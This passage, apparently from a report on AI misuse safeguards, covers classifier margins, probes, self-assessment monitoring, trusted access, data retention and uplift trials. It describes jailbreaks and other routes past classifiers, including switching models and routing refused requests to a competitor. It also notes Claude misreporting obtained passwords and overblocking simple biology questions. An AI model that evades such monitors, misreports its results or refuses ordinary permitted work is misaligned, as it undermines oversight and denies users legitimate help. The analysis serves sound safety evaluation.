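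Anthropic also sets its thresholds to catch some requests it believes are harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, which makes a harmful one less likely to slip past. The margin also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, since someone who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only material that was probably harmless.

Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers illustrate where a margin can fall. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

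| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network's defences by breaking in | Block, until better access controls exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow, with some false positives |

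Security professionals routinely do high-risk dual-use work, often under contract to the company whose network they are attacking. Whether the work is legitimate depends on who they are and who has authorised them. A classifier can't establish either from the text of a request, so even a better classifier would not remove the need to check who the user is.

A fallback makes a wide margin more tolerable for users. At Fable 5's launch, the student with the vaccine question would have received an answer from Claude Opus 4.8. Fewer than 5% of all sessions involved a fallback, but a biologist would have met the safeguards constantly, while a programmer might never have noticed them. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public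 model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the fallback. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on a rewritten constitution, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on helping to develop frontier AI models, and Anthropic did not tell users when it applied. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). After criticism, the company apologised, made the restriction visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Even a rarely applied restriction, if hidden, gives every user a reason to wonder whether a poor answer is the best the model can do.

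### Rare harm and false alarms

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms, because most conversations are harmless. In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 conversations with a model, 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 95 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags would be correct.

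In general, the share of flags that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *s* is the share of harmful ones that the classifier catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate. When *p* is tiny, *f* affects the result far more than *s* does. In the example, catching all 100 harmful conversations would leave the share of correct flags at about 1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to almost 9%.

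Whether 9,999 false alarms are tolerable depends on how the developer responds to an alarm. Most users will put up with a slightly weaker model answering their question. But if the developer closes an account after every alarm, it will punish about a hundred innocent people for every guilty one.

A second, stronger check helps a good deal. Suppose it examines only the flagged conversations, and that it too catches 95% of the harmful ones it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The developer can also loosen the first check, so that it catches 99% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The results, still invented, would be:

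| Arrangement | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Conversations the stronger check examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0 |
| First check, then stronger check | 90 | 100 | 10,094 |
| Looser first check, then stronger check | 94 | 500 | 50,094 |

Using two checks in sequence cuts false alarms from 9,999 to about 100 but misses 5 more harmful conversations. Loosening the first check recovers most of those. If the second, stronger check costs 100 times as much per conversation as the first, using both costs about a fiftieth as much as running the stronger check on everything, or about a seventeenth if the first check is loosened.

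The arithmetic assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. In practice, a harmless question about growing viruses may well confuse both of them.

### The second generation of classifiers

Anthropic's newer classifiers use this arrangement, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed it. Anthropic first replaced separate input and output checks with one classifier that scores the request and answer together, since some answers look harmless without the question that prompted them. Red teams found about half as many serious jailbreaks per attempt against this design, but it cost 50% more to run. Anthropic then put a cheaper classifier in front, which passed about 10% of traffic to the more expensive one. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.

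The last step was to replace the low-compute classifier with a probe. As a model processes text, it produces intermediate numbers called activations. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. According to Anthropic, activations can contain signs of a harmful request before the model has written any of its answer. A probe also adds very little computation, because the model has already produced the activations. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needed about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

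A single odd word can push a probe's score up, so the system averages the scores over neighbouring tokens. When the average crosses a threshold, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. This combination works better than either alone. The probe and the classifier agreed less with each other than two ordinary classifiers did, which is useful because each can catch mistakes the other misses. OpenAI also starts with a check that takes little compute, but that check only detects whether the content concerns a dangerous subject such as biology.

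Anthropic tested the finished system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, with blocking turned off. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries. It used 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation. Red teams spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to break the new system, and found one serious jailbreak but no universal one.

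The reduction in computation is the most solid of these improvements. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% false-positive rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but they measured 0.073% for a previous-generation system, so false positives probably fell much less than that comparison suggests. The evidence on robustness is also weaker than the number of red-teaming hours suggests. Red teams broke the previous generation at a rate that would have produced three or four serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. They found one this time, but luck could account for much of the difference. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version just before the probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

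### Review after the answer

A classifier that runs during a conversation must return a result within moments. Later review can take longer, compare many conversations, and involve people, who judge ambiguous cases better than software does. But people are slow, and having them read conversations intrudes on users' privacy, so the developer needs a way to choose which conversations they review.

Anthropic now has Claude do the first sorting of its conversations for possible misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes the method. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude returns a compact record of whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, how urgently a person should review it, and why. Claude can reuse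 its processing of the conversation, which is still in memory, whereas a separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation from the start.

The Chinese news article *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that self-assessment increases computing by less than 2% and that users do not see it. To train Claude in self-assessment, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, apply the full safety rules and write example assessments for Claude to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for matching the stronger model's categories and priorities. In a comparison of four model sizes, the smallest found about 16% of violations and the largest 96%.

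On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures compare self-assessment with another classifier, a stronger and more expensive model with detailed instructions, so they do not mean that Anthropic finds 78% of all misuse. An attack that both systems overlook isn't counted as a miss, and a harmful conversation that only self-assessment flags is counted as a false positive.

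As in the invented example, a false-positive rate of 1% would also give human reviewers far too many harmless conversations to read if they had to check every flag. The priority score helps, and so does grouping, because fifty odd conversations from the same customer are much stronger evidence than one. According to 凤凰网, the system groups each day's flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to the safety team. In one case, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. Zhang and colleagues also credit the method with revealing large-scale misuse that nothing else had caught. Such cases are better evidence of its value than the percentages because they don't depend on another classifier's output.

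O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, raises the objection that if someone has talked a model into helping, whatever persuaded it may work again when the same model has to report the conversation. A separate classifier understands less but has not been part of the conversation. The objection has some force. 凤凰网 reported that when Anthropic tried using self-assessment to block attacks in real time, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. The article attributes this to feedback, since attackers who see a block can keep trying until something works. Silent review gives them no such feedback. Self-assessment is therefore a reasonable addition to independent classifiers, but it would be a poor replacement for them. O'Shei expects companies to use both.

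Later review also depends on stored conversations, and Anthropic's 30-day retention rule is awkward for businesses that do not want the company to hold their data. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* on the public beta of a system for these customers. The system looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

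### How well the layers combine

If three safeguards each missed one attack in ten, and their failures were unrelated, one attack in a thousand would get past all three. The failures of real safeguards are partly related, so developers have to measure what each safeguard adds.

Sharma and colleagues ran a random sample of their red team's prompts against versions of the model with increasing protection. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and about 14% after refusal training. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because the red team, in trying to get past the classifiers, had often changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer what they wanted. Refusal training may look weaker here than it is, because these prompts came from determined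 attackers and it is most useful against people who simply ask.

A single setting can also disable several layers at once. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so anyone who reviewed those exchanges later would have had no flags to start from.

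## Controls on access and responses to detected misuse

A classifier that scores one conversation at a time has no information about who the user is or what they asked yesterday. This context sometimes matters more than the wording of a request. A request to break into a hospital's network may come from a criminal or from a tester the hospital has hired, and thirty questions that look harmless separately may be parts of a harmful plan. Developers therefore check some users' identities, keep records of how people use the most capable models, and act against accounts that look dangerous.

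### Identity checks, limits and bans

An identity check connects an account to a real person or organisation. The developer can then consider the user's profession, and a banned user needs a new identity as well as a new email address to return. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals who want OpenAI's less restricted cybersecurity models must pass a government ID check.

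The check establishes who opened an account, but not who is using it today. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions misuse by people who had stolen the login credentials of legitimate businesses. OpenAI guards against this by requiring individuals in its cyber programme to register a physical security key, and it withdraws their access if they remove the key. OpenAI also had to remove some individuals from the programme after it found a technical fault in its verification process.

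A developer can act only on information it has collected. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Usage limits cap how much an account can do in a given period. Companies set them largely for pricing and capacity reasons, but they also slow down an attacker who needs many attempts, though they don't hinder one who needs only a single answer. Slowing attackers fits the aim in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* of making any remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that the company could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

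Suspensions and bans let a developer add up evidence that is too weak to act on by itself. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of the requests in a well-disguised attack and 0.1% of an ordinary user's requests. If *q* is the chance of a flag on each request, the chance of at least two flags in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ − *nq*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹. For 100 requests, this gives:

| User | Chance of losing an account if one flag is enough | Chance if it takes two flags |
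|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Attacker with one account | 87% | 60% |
| Attacker who splits the requests among ten accounts | 87% (at least one account) | 15% (at least one account) |

Waiting for a second flag spares nearly all ordinary users and still catches most attackers who use a single account. But it misses most attackers who use ten, unless the developer can tell that the accounts belong to the same attacker. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes distillation, or copying a model, as an industrial operation that often involves thousands of fake accounts.

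The example assumes that flags are independent of one another, which is unfair to a virologist whose ordinary questions set off the classifier every day. Unless the evidence is overwhelming, a temporary suspension while a person reads the conversations is therefore a better first response than a ban.

Closing an account doesn't stop the user from going to another company's model, so a credible threat to life is still worth reporting to the police, who can deal with the person. But a mistaken report could bring officers to the home of a novelist researching a plot, and it reveals conversations the user thought were private. A report should therefore require much stronger evidence than a suspension. Developers can also warn governments about misuse methods and campaigns. In June 2026 Anthropic committed to notifying the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.

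### Trusted access

Trusted access programmes give vetted users a model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic started one, Project Glasswing, in April 2026 to share Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools.

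Glasswing later added about 150 organisations in over fifteen countries. SecurityWeek reported that the expansion focused on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements. That leaves out most network defenders, so in October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which any security team can apply to join. The programme has three tiers, and Glasswing's members are moving into the one called Specialized Access.

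The Life Sciences Verification Program serves a similar purpose for biology. Anthropic developed it with the US government and enrolled the first participants by the end of August, when access to Mythos 5.1 was still limited to organisations in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply through the program for access to the newest Mythos model.

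OpenAI's cyber programme is called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes access for selected institutions. The main terms are:

| Programme | Who qualifies | What the developer loosens | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Security professionals who pass vetting | Cyber classifiers, by an amount that depends on the tier | Remaining classifiers; 30-day data retention by default on Mythos |
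| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Vetted life scientists | Biology safeguards, to allow professional research | All other safeguards; 30-day data retention by default |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Adults and organisations doing authorised defensive work | Refusals on some models, for work such as malware analysis | Standard safeguards on the newest models |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Approved organisations | Refusals on the newest models and on specialised cyber models | Some blocks; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
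| Life Science Research Special Access Program (OpenAI) | Selected institutions with good biosafety and security | Limits on detail in dual-use answers | Blocks on weaponisation; monitoring for abuse |

OpenAI requires stricter vetting for more capable models. A Blue member gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but needs Red approval to get fewer from GPT-6.2 Astra. The reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them for particular people or projects, which limits the damage if one employee's account is compromised. Members may not pass the reduced refusals on to their own customers.

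Vetting an organisation doesn't establish that everyone inside it is trustworthy, and a malicious scientist at a respected institute would pass almost any identity check. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the application for another of its biology programmes, addresses this risk through contractual duties. Applicants must confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as periodic access reviews, and a named person responsible for insider threats. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access, and OpenAI can suspend or end their access at its sole discretion. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that identity and use-case checks will not stop all misuse.

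Critics also object to the power these controls give AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that these companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. If the tools are too dangerous to release to everyone, someone has to decide who gets them, and an open application is fairer than a list of invited partners. But an applicant who fails OpenAI's individual verification gets no details of the checks behind the result, and support staff can't override it. A small security firm could lose business to a rival without learning why it was turned down. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

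Developers can reduce the number of people who need vetting by making the ordinary safeguards more precise. Since its release, all Fable 5.1 users have been able to look for software vulnerabilities, but requests to write code that exploits them still go to a weaker model. So many programmers who only want to check their own code no longer need special access.

### Harm spread over many requests

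Suppose a fraudster wants to trick companies into paying false invoices. They ask a model who handles payments at a firm, then ask for a polite reminder about an overdue bill, and then for help laying out an invoice. An honest bookkeeper might send all three requests. The fraud becomes visible when the same account makes such requests for 300 firms, or when twenty new accounts make them in the same week. A better classifier of individual requests would not solve this problem, because each request contains too little evidence.

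Anthropic has a 30-day retention rule mainly because its systems can recognise some misuse only by examining many requests together. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples. Repeated jailbreak attempts are also easier to identify as a group. If the company deleted each exchange as soon as a classifier had scored it, it could not compare later exchanges with earlier ones.

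The reasoning for retaining data is sound, but how much misuse this reveals is an empirical question. Anthropic says it has seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, but it gives no figures for how much of this was found only through stored data. Its argument also doesn't establish that 30 days is the right period, since a patient attacker could spread the work over three months.

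### The cost to privacy

The policy made little difference to people with personal accounts, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. It mainly affected businesses with zero data retention agreements, under which the developer does not keep their requests and answers. Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that the new rule overrode these agreements. A law firm may have promised its clients that no outside company will hold their documents, and the law may restrict who can see a bank's or drug company's records. A thief could also steal any stored copy, or a court could demand it.

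Anthropic first responded by limiting who could read the stored conversations. By default, no employee can. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic does not train models on the data and deletes it after 30 days, unless its systems have flagged the material or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. These are sensible precautions against curious employees, but they do not help a customer that is obliged to keep the data from leaving its control.

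In 2026, after consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced its second answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets businesses keep the records in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of the records for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee needs to read the conversations.

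This works well if the culprit is a rogue employee or an outsider with a stolen password, because the customer wants to catch them and knows what normal work looks like. But if the customer itself were the culprit, the warning would go to the people it was about. The system therefore depends on choosing carefully which customers may use it. Suspicious accounts at different companies may also be harder to connect when each company holds its own records.

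Until the system is ready for them, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal business. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave at least 30 days as the default in November 2026, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change, which the article treats as a reversal after pressure from businesses. The exemption is still a concession, because Anthropic has temporarily given up stored data that it called necessary for effective detection. For these customers, it relies instead on its real-time classifiers, its other enforcement systems and the customers' good standing.

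OpenAI has a competing method, Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that the method looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI now requires it for customers who want to use GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention.

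### Finding and repairing weaknesses

A developer can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about, and the person who finds one may prefer to sell it or show it off. A bounty gives them a reason to report it instead. By May 2025, Anthropic was paying for reports of universal jailbreaks and had hired outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. This monitoring can find jailbreaks that the bounty misses, since a criminal who already profits from one is unlikely to report it for a reward.

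In June 2026 Anthropic opened a channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive reports of security flaws. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. To decide which reports are most urgent, it proposed scoring each jailbreak on four questions: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily other people can obtain it. A jailbreak that anyone can copy from a website and use on the first try needs a faster fix than one that takes an expert a week. Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe class as soon as it had confirmed the severity, but it set no deadline for the other classes.

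Developers often repair a safeguard by retraining a classifier. Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's account doesn't give the date of Amazon's report, but the new classifier was ready by June 30, 18 days after the government restricted the model because of the report. Fable 5 was offline during those 18 days, so nobody could exploit the weakness. A developer that leaves its model running during a repair has to rely on monitoring and bans.

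The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Maintaining safeguards therefore includes loosening them as well as tightening them. At the end of August, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with cyber safeguards that interrupted an average programming session about 60% less often than before. Part of the reduction came from allowing people to look for vulnerabilities, the same general kind of work that Amazon's researchers had to bypass safeguards to get in June.

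## Whether frontier models give malicious users real help

Safeguards cost developers computing power and staff time, and they sometimes cost honest users an answer. The case for accepting these costs has four premises:

1. Frontier models can give malicious users real help in causing serious harm.
2. Those users cannot readily get the same help elsewhere.
3. Restricting particular uses is better than withholding the model or relying on other defences.
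4. Imperfect safeguards still reduce harm enough to be worth their costs.

The other three premises would hardly matter if premise 1 were false, because safeguards would then keep nothing useful from malicious users. The evidence for premise 1 is strongest in computer hacking, where criminals and spies have used models in successful attacks. In biology, the evidence comes from tests rather than attacks, and it is stronger for trained scientists than for novices. In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treated the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a future event.

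### How researchers measure uplift

The cheapest method is a knowledge test. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties. Tests like this used to help rule out danger, since a model that failed them was unlikely to be much use to a malicious user. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that models now beat experts on most of these tests, so they no longer provide this reassurance. But a high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, because specialists write the questions, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

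Developers also have specialists work with a model and judge how it compares with a human colleague. This method can assess open-ended planning, which is hard to score automatically, but it relies on the opinions of a few people.

Controlled trials, which compare people with and without access to a model, measure uplift directly, but they are slow and expensive. The largest one in biology cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it ran.

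### What the biology trials found

Two studies published in February 2026 tested what novices could do with the models of mid-2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave them problems to solve at a computer, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had them work in a laboratory. Anthropic also ran exercises with trained scientists for Claude Mythos 5 and described them in the model's system card, which reports its safety tests.

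| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest | Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work, modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence | 5.2% of those with models finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without |
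| Anthropic, crop disease | Six PhD biologists, each paired with an AI specialist | A defence against an engineered crop disease, in 16 hours | Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams with one |
| Anthropic, chemistry | Seven PhD chemists with the model and three with only the internet | Planning a novel chemical agent | Mostly moderate uplift, with practical problems left unsolved |

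In the computer-based study, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that experts also took. The models alone often scored higher than novices did with them, so the participants probably did not use the models as well as they could have. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The study is weakened by the fact that participants knew whether they had a model, and that just ten people did all the multiple-choice and short written tasks, alternating between working with models and without.

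The main result of the laboratory trial was that participants with and without AI models showed no significant difference in success. Everyone could use ordinary websites, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy, with nobody to teach them. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

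These numbers are too small to rule out a useful effect. If models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, and so had others. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their respondents' forecast was that 27% would succeed with models and 12% without. After the results came out, several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

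People with models did better on most of the trial's other measures. Of these participants, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the people with models completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore that mid-2025 models give novices a modest benefit, though they may give none and are unlikely to give a very large one.

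Anthropic's crop exercise is more worrying, because it suggests that the model can make up for a missing specialist. A weapons programme that used it this way might not need to recruit one of the few people in the world with the right knowledge. Expert graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. But only six teams took part and all of them had the model, so the time saved is only an estimate. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory either.

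The specialists who tested Mythos 5 on chemical weapons found that it helped most when the user already knew a lot. It made arithmetic errors, and it presented invented quantities as confidently as ones it had looked up. Users could tell the two apart only by recalculating the quantities, which generally requires a chemist's knowledge.

### The viral-shell test

Anthropic also tested Mythos 5 on a step in designing adeno-associated viruses, which carry genes into patients' cells in gene therapy. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs such viruses, supplied unpublished results for genetically modified versions. The models had to predict how each modification would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. According to Anthropic, Mythos-class models outperformed protein language models, specialised systems trained on protein sequences, without being explicitly trained for the task.

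Because the results were unpublished, the models are unlikely to have memorised them. The test is therefore good evidence that a general-purpose model can do a real biological design task that used to require specialised software.

The result is much weaker evidence of help with a weapon. Anthropic described shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and a virus whose shell assembles correctly may still be unable to spread between people or make anyone ill. No human took part in the comparison, so the test measured the model's ability rather than how much it would help a person. A skilled biologist could also already use the specialised software. Anthropic still cited the result as an example of why it blocked most biology requests on Fable 5. It also blocked them because it was concerned that well-resourced malicious actors would seek help with very risky research.

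### Decisions to strengthen safeguards

Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company commits to stronger protection. Anthropic first activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) measures in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, though it was not certain that the model had crossed the threshold. These measures mainly defend against chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with what Anthropic calls relatively modest resources and expertise. Zhang, Knight and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials contributed to the decision, because novices with the model did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon. They also criticise earlier trials of this kind for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

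OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as having "High" biological capability, meaning it could give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and was acting as a precaution.

Both companies acted because they could not rule out that their models were dangerous, so neither decision proves that they were. This is a reasonable standard for a hosted model, because the developer can loosen its safeguards later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier. METR also argues that good classifiers probably take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to prove the danger will not have them ready in time. But a precaution that keeps useful answers from researchers still needs regular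 review, or it could stay in place indefinitely even if the danger is never confirmed.

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1, though it found it hard to be fully confident of this. It concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It still added classifiers against frontier biology research to Fable 5.

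gentic.news argues that yes-or-no thresholds bias companies towards finding that a model has not crossed them, and that intermediate warning levels would encourage more caution. The criticism is fair, because weak evidence of a dangerous ability can easily end up recorded as a "no". Anthropic avoided the worst consequence by adding protections without waiting for a "yes".

Anthropic did not declare CB-2 crossed in its August 2026 Risk Report either, which covered all its models, but it expressed substantial uncertainty. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the 186-page document, two of the report's four risk ratings worsened and none rose above "low". One of the two was the rating for known chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic revised because its biological classifiers had lapsed for eleven months on contractor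 platforms. The change therefore reflected a safeguard failure and is not evidence that the models had become better at biology. Anthropic reached the same conclusions about both thresholds for Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

### Hacking with AI help

Attackers have already used models, and the clearest examples are in computer security. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to spy on roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a handful of successful intrusions. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, reports that Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, but adds that some researchers urge caution because there has been little independent validation. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators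 had to check its results.

A state spy agency already knows how to break into computers, so it mostly gained labour from Claude. The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) suggest that attackers with fewer resources can gain more. A lone French-speaking activist used Claude to develop a way to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular system for running websites, and broke into at least four sites. In the same operation, the activist took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

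A group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage also benefited. It set up AI agents that checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and, if so, rewrote the software until it escaped detection. Defenders normally rely on each new detection to slow an attacker down, and automated rewriting could remove much of that advantage.

Real crimes have no control group, and some of these attackers would have succeeded without Claude. Anthropic judges uplift in such cases by how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of an attack, which leaves room for interpretation. Still, the attacks were real, and the models carried out much of the work. Anthropic found no hacking with Fable or Mythos, so attackers got this help from its less capable models. In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers now differed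 from low-risk ones in how well they could organise AI systems to carry out an attack, rather than in technical skill.

For hacking, then, premise 1 is well supported.

### Biological research that Anthropic investigated

The September report also describes five biological cases. All involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, so none of the five is a proven example of misuse.

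In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The virus causes fever and severe pain, and the research was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developers had arranged for a competitor's model to answer requests that Claude refused, which is relevant to premise 2. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the research continued with Claude's help in editing.

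The second researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the help limited and largely clerical.

Safeguards did much less in the other three cases. One customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the classifiers did not intervene. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mainly for therapeutic purposes, and one told it to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports. The classifiers let most of this through by design, because they were meant to keep novices from making known weapons.

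The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* argues that the report settled whether anyone would try to misuse AI, and that readers should neither dismiss its findings nor overreact to them. The biological cases show that scientists doing risky work want frontier models badly enough to evade the controls on them, but they provide little evidence of how much Claude advanced that work. Anthropic did not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat. When it reviewed 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

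### Objections and replies

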